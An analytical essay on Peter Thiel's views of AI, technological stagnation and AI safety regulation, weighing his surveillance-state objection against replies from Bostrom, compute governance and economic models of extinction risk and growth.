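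ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed Thiel's estimate of what AI could do. In February 2023 he told Hewitt that it was probably the biggest event in technology since the iPhone, but he doubted that it would be "a complete world revolution". A year later, in an interview for Conversations with Tyler, he called large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, "a big breakthrough". He was unsure how much AI would raise GDP and how much it would raise inequality. The answer matters for step three, because growth that went mainly to the owners of AI companies would not give most people the sense of getting ahead that Friedman describes.

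In that conversation, an audience member asked about the forces that might stop AI, and Thiel objected to the assumption that AI was the only technology that mattered. He said the word "technology" had already narrowed to mean computing and was perhaps now narrowing further to mean AI. He called this a sign of the "centralizing stagnation that we should be trying to get out of". When another questioner asked about people whom AI might leave without useful work, Thiel said he would still favour AI even if someone convinced him that it would replace workers, because he expected things to go very badly without it.

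Thiel therefore supports AI less because he is confident in it than because he thinks poorly of the alternative. In the first half of the October 2024 Hoover Institution interview, he said that ChatGPT had passed the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people that it is human. The interviewer, Peter Robinson, asked whether this was as important a turning point as 1945. Thiel chose a smaller comparison, the internet in the late 1990s.

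If that comparison is right, AI should bring a real but limited revival. American total factor productivity grew faster between 1991 and 2007, a period that includes the internet boom, than in the 1980s. But it grew more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s, and the revival did not last.

Thiel had not changed his mind by 2026. In the Salient interview he talked about an "AI revolution", mainly to complain that universities had contributed so little to it when they should have dominated the basic research. He did not say that AI would end the stagnation. When the magazine asked what could undo it, he said private companies could still make progress "at the margins", and admitted that this answer always felt like propaganda. He also said that a kindergarten teacher or a waiter does much the same job as a hundred years ago.

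### AI at the end of 2026

AI has since advanced faster than Thiel expected. He told Cowen in February 2024 that people he knew thought it would solve all the problems in the US Math Olympiad, a high school contest, within three to five years. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which met the gold-medal standard. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

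The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by "time horizon". A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, most of which involve software, and estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. This is very fast progress, and the late-1990s internet now looks like too modest a comparison for what AI can do.

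The effect on the economy is much harder to see. American output per hour is still growing a little more slowly than it did on average from 1950 to 2009, and nobody can say how much of that growth comes from AI. Studies of particular workplaces do find gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by about 15 per cent among more than 5,000 customer support agents. But *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI users in 11 Danish occupations saved only about 3 per cent of their working time, with no significant effect on pay or hours. Both studies used data from before the current models, so they probably understate what AI can do for a worker today.

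The largest measured effect is inside the AI industry. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to help from AI. This matters for the stagnation thesis because Bloom and colleagues found that each researcher was producing less and less progress. If AI can do researchers' work, a country could increase its research effort without finding more scientists. So far, though, this speed-up is within computing, which Thiel would count as progress in bits.

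### Why faster AI may not mean faster growth

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Mathematical proofs and most of METR's tasks have checkable answers, so the most impressive results may be a poor guide to the rest of the economy. METR does find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but improvement is also hardest to measure on those tasks.

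Their main argument has some historical support. Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories took about four decades to get the full benefit of electricity. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories so that each machine could have its own motor.

AI might spread faster than electricity did, because it needs no new wiring and can help with its own adoption. If AI systems come to do most research and run whole companies, new firms might replace old ones before the old ones reorganise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume it leads to superintelligence.

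Thiel told Kristol something similar in 2014. He argued that Uber and Airbnb had grown so quickly in a legal grey area that politicians could no longer shut them down without putting tens of thousands of people out of work. He thought technology could sometimes move faster than politics, but that this was much harder where a company needs permission before it starts, and he could not see how medicine would advance without a less onerous FDA.

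Thiel's view on medicine is close to that of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. An AI system may design a better drug or reactor, but the drug still needs a clinical trial and somebody still has to license and build the reactor. These obstacles come from the rules and habits of medicine, energy and construction, and AI companies would face them even in a country with no AI safety regulation.

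## The case against AI safety regulation and the replies to it

Thiel objects to AI safety regulation mainly because he thinks enforcing it would require a surveillance state. He made this argument most fully in the October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution. Nobody wants such a state for its own sake, he argued, but people who are scared enough of nuclear war, engineered viruses or AI will accept one. In his view, AI would have to be controlled worldwide, and stopping people from programming it would require somebody to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". A state with that much power would have no outside rival, and Thiel thinks nobody could reverse it if it became totalitarian.

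Thiel presents this as the solution to a plot hole in two religious stories from the early twentieth century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson. In both, the Antichrist takes over the world without a believable method, mostly by giving hypnotic speeches. Thiel thinks that now that nuclear weapons exist, the Antichrist could believably take over by talking about Armageddon all the time and offering to save everyone from it.

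Thiel told the interviewer that there was some truth to all the other dangers, and that he wanted to add totalitarian world government to the list of existential risks, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He would worry about it most, because he thinks no one else does. He said that newspapers discuss Armageddon freely, while anyone who brings up the Antichrist seems to come from another planet. He suspects that people play down the danger of a world state because they see it as the solution to all the other dangers.

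### What Bostrom proposed

Thiel's main evidence that people want such a state is "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because they need materials that are very hard to make. If anyone could have built one in a kitchen, a few murderous people could have destroyed the world's cities.

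Bostrom considers four ways to survive a black ball: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two have limited promise and that general protection would require the other two. Thiel did not invent the alarming idea of mass surveillance, since Bostrom himself sketches a system in which everyone wears a constantly monitored device with cameras and microphones.

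But Thiel turns a conditional argument into a recommendation. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the urn contains no black ball. He says that the case for surveillance and global governance is only as strong as the probability that it contains one, and he warns that both could entrench a tyranny. Thiel also told the interviewer that Bostrom's solution would force people "to not have too diverse a set of views". But Bostrom was writing about motives, such as the wish to kill as many people as possible, and he doubted that changing them would be enough. His main examples involve nuclear weapons, climate change and a physics experiment that goes wrong, and whether AI belongs with them is a separate question.

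### From Oxford to Nashville

Thiel made an early version of the case in a speech at Oxford in early 2023. According to WORLD's *A remarkable word of warning*, he argued that too much fear of global warming, nuclear disaster or pandemics leads to the Antichrist, and that losing human freedom would be the true existential threat.

By October 2024 Thiel was fairly generous to advocates of AI safety. In the first half of his Hoover Institution interview, he said that if he had to score the debate in Silicon Valley, "the effective altruists are winning the argument". Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, supplies much of the money and many of the people for AI safety. Thiel dismissed talk of a godlike AI as nonsense but took more ordinary dangers seriously. For example, an army might let a drone act without a human operator because an enemy can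 jam the operator's signal, and an arms race with China could make such weapons hard to refuse.

Thiel was much harsher in four private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him describing the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Thiel named Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". The description fits Yudkowsky badly, because he wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, not all science. He also founded the Singularity Institute, which Thiel helped to fund.

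In October 2025, the Guardian reported on recordings of these lectures, in which Thiel said, "The existential risk pushes us towards stagnation and distracts us from it," as quoted in Michaelson's *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*. Thiel meant that fear of catastrophe leads people to slow technology down and stops them noticing the slowdown. Michaelson objects that Thiel has turned the virtue of prudence into a sin. He also points out that in the biblical passage Thiel relies on, "peace and safety" is what complacent people say just before disaster strikes, not the Antichrist's slogan. The passage praises those who expect the disaster.

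*Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for the November 2025 issue of the religious journal First Things, gives the historical background. A 1946 propaganda film, "One World or None?", presented international control of atomic energy as a matter of life or death. Thiel and Wolfe recast the choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and say a Christian can answer "Neither". They hope for a narrow third way but do not describe it. According to Reason, Thiel also declined in San Francisco to offer a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist.

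Thiel took his Antichrist lectures to Rome in March 2026. The National Catholic Reporter noted that Catholic universities there denied any official involvement. Fortune (2026) reports a complaint in Avvenire, the Italian bishops' newspaper, that Thiel's Antichrist could be "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". The criticism is fair, because a definition that broad includes ordinary regulators, such as drug inspectors, as well as a world dictator.

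Thiel's next essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, July 2026), is about Pope Benedict XVI's belief that he was living in the end times. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that worry the young. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes the essay as a portrait of a technocrat who builds regulatory regimes, but it makes no argument about regulating AI.

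Thiel returned to AI in Nashville, where he lectured for about six hours over four Mondays in September and October 2026 (Motycka, *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*). *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes recordings of the first two lectures that Politico obtained. In them, Thiel accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves more popular. He also said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Two years earlier he had thought the same people were winning the argument. In the reported passages, he comments on their motives and state of mind but does not answer their case.

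### Whether controlling AI needs a world government

Most AI safety rules so far are national or regional. The European Union's AI Act makes companies assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful general-purpose models. A 2025 California law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Governments can enforce rules like these without monitoring keystrokes, by fining companies that do business in their territory, as they do with drug and aircraft makers.

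*On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen comparing this sort of protection to the fire code, which is expensive and disliked by many people but keeps everyone safer. Nielsen includes surveillance among the things that make the code work, so the comparison is somewhat awkward for critics of Thiel.

Thiel's best reply is that national rules cannot stop somebody from building a dangerous system elsewhere, so anyone who truly fears extinction will end up asking for more than national rules. Yudkowsky, for example, called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs in a March 2023 article for Time, and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Thiel's argument is strong against that proposal but much weaker against testing and audits, and he rarely separates the two.

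Even a worldwide halt might need less surveillance than he supposes. "Computing Power and the Governance of AI" (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, points out that training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which inspectors can count. Governments could therefore monitor chip sales and data centres without monitoring ordinary programmers. This would become harder if better methods let developers train dangerous systems with far fewer chips, or if companies published models that others could adapt. If dangerous AI becomes cheap enough to build, it will resemble Bostrom's kitchen-made bomb, and Thiel will be closer to right about how much surveillance is needed to control it.

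Nuclear weapons are the closest historical test. First Things quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, agreeing that without world government the world faced atomic warfare. Eighty years later, the world has had neither atomic warfare nor a world government. States signed treaties, let inspectors into reactors and deterred one another, though they came close to nuclear war several times. This history counts against Oppenheimer's fear and also against Thiel's, since partial controls did not grow into a world state.

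Thiel's own advice on trade suggests a similar middle course. He told the Hoover Institution that countries should negotiate trade treaties but send negotiators who don't believe in free trade, because they will fight over the details. He hasn't explained why people who distrust world government couldn't negotiate an AI treaty the same way.

### Extinction, tyranny and precaution

If world government is so frightening because it could be irreversible, extinction should be at least as frightening. A global tyranny might split or decay over several centuries, but extinction would leave nobody to try again. Thiel could reply that he wants people to worry about both, and that tyranny deserves extra attention because it is ignored. Effective altruists reason similarly when they look for neglected problems. But neglect only shows where more effort might do the most good, not which danger is likelier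 or worse.

Researchers on existential risk have not neglected it either. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited, includes a chapter on permanent totalitarianism by the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues, as Thiel does, that world government would make it more likely. Thiel's theological version of the claim, that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist, is also doubtful. Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, calls it "odd (and untrue)".

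Thiel has also conceded that a world with faster technological progress might have destroyed itself, which implies that precaution can be worthwhile. He could answer that people took precautions against the wrong things. Fear of nuclear technology held back power stations, while the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew to about 70,000 by the mid-1980s. This is a strong argument for choosing carefully what to restrict, but AI safety advocates can use it too, because rules for the few most powerful AI systems are much better targeted than a general suspicion of technology.

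Many of those advocates want faster progress in other fields. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, announced a $120 million fund in 2025 to speed up economic growth and scientific progress, partly by removing obstacles to housing and energy. Thiel might say that this is wishful, since AI is the field that is making progress. But a government can repeal any bad rules that are holding back reactors and medicines whether or not it regulates AI.

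### Thiel's interests

Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, applies the description to Thiel himself, citing his $40 billion fortune, his influence and his technology for helping the state watch its citizens.

A financial interest is a good reason to check an argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Thiel was also worrying about stagnation long before the current AI boom. His financial interests conflict as well, because his AI investments would probably gain from light regulation, while Palantir could sell its software to any government that wanted to enforce strict rules.

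Thiel's fear of a global surveillance state is hard to reconcile with his co-founding of a company that sells surveillance tools. He comes closest to an answer when he calls the United States both the natural centre of a future world state and the centre of resistance to it. On that view, strengthening American power might prevent a world state or help to build one.

### How much risk growth could justify

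What Thiel expects of AI is also in tension with what he wants from it. If AI is about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s, it will not end the stagnation, and slowing it a little would do little harm. If it is powerful enough to transform the economy, it is probably also powerful enough to do far more damage. He might hope for something in between, but his own drone example shows that even fairly limited AI can be dangerous.

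The economist Charles Jones puts numbers on the trade-off in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use it for as long as it likes and then switch it off, after which both the growth and the risk stop. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

growth rate ÷ annual risk of extinction > value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption

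Jones starts the right-hand side at 6, based on what Americans will give up to avoid small risks of death. The left-hand side is 10, so society should start. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and the right-hand side rises. How fast it rises depends on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the right-hand side rises by 0.1 a year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people consume about 55 times as much as at the start, and there is a 33 per cent chance that everyone has died.

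If the benefit of extra consumption falls off faster, at another rate that economists commonly use, society should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption is up 57 per cent. Changing this one assumption about the value of being very rich lowers the acceptable cumulative risk from one in three to about one in 23.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much AI would raise growth. By Jones's rule, AI that added only one percentage point to growth would not be worth starting if the annual risk of extinction were above about 0.17 per cent.

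This example favours Thiel in some ways. It assumes that growth is zero without AI, which is his worst case, and it gives no weight to future generations who would never exist. But Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also greatly extends their lives, because the benefit is then extra years of life as well as higher income. The example also assumes that the only choice is between adopting AI and going without it, whereas good safety rules would try to make AI less dangerous. If rules halved the annual risk and cut growth from 10 to 8 per cent, the ratio on the left would rise from 10 to 16, and the rules would be well worth the lost growth.

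Thiel's case gets more support from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's "Existential Risk and Growth" (2024), which shows how slower growth can raise the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose today's technology carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until people develop something safer. The total risk is about 39 per cent if that takes 50 years, but about 22 per cent if it takes 25. Growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In the model, the annual risk first rises with technology and then falls, so a society that stagnates near the peak continues to face a high risk each year.

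The result changes if the danger comes from each new invention. Training ten increasingly powerful AI systems poses the same ten risks whether it takes five years or twenty. If haste leaves less time to test each system, going faster increases the total risk, as many AI safety advocates fear. The benefit of getting richer also depends on people spending the money on safety, so the model doesn't support combining faster growth with a refusal to regulate.

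In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow how quickly its models gain new abilities, so that safety work could catch up. Tuddenham reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed the call. Their companies sell AI, so they are hardly Luddites, although established companies can also benefit when everyone agrees to slow down. Such a slowdown would not need a world government if the leading developers all kept to it. Thiel's strongest remaining point is that if one of them refused, the others would have to give up the slowdown or find a way to enforce it.
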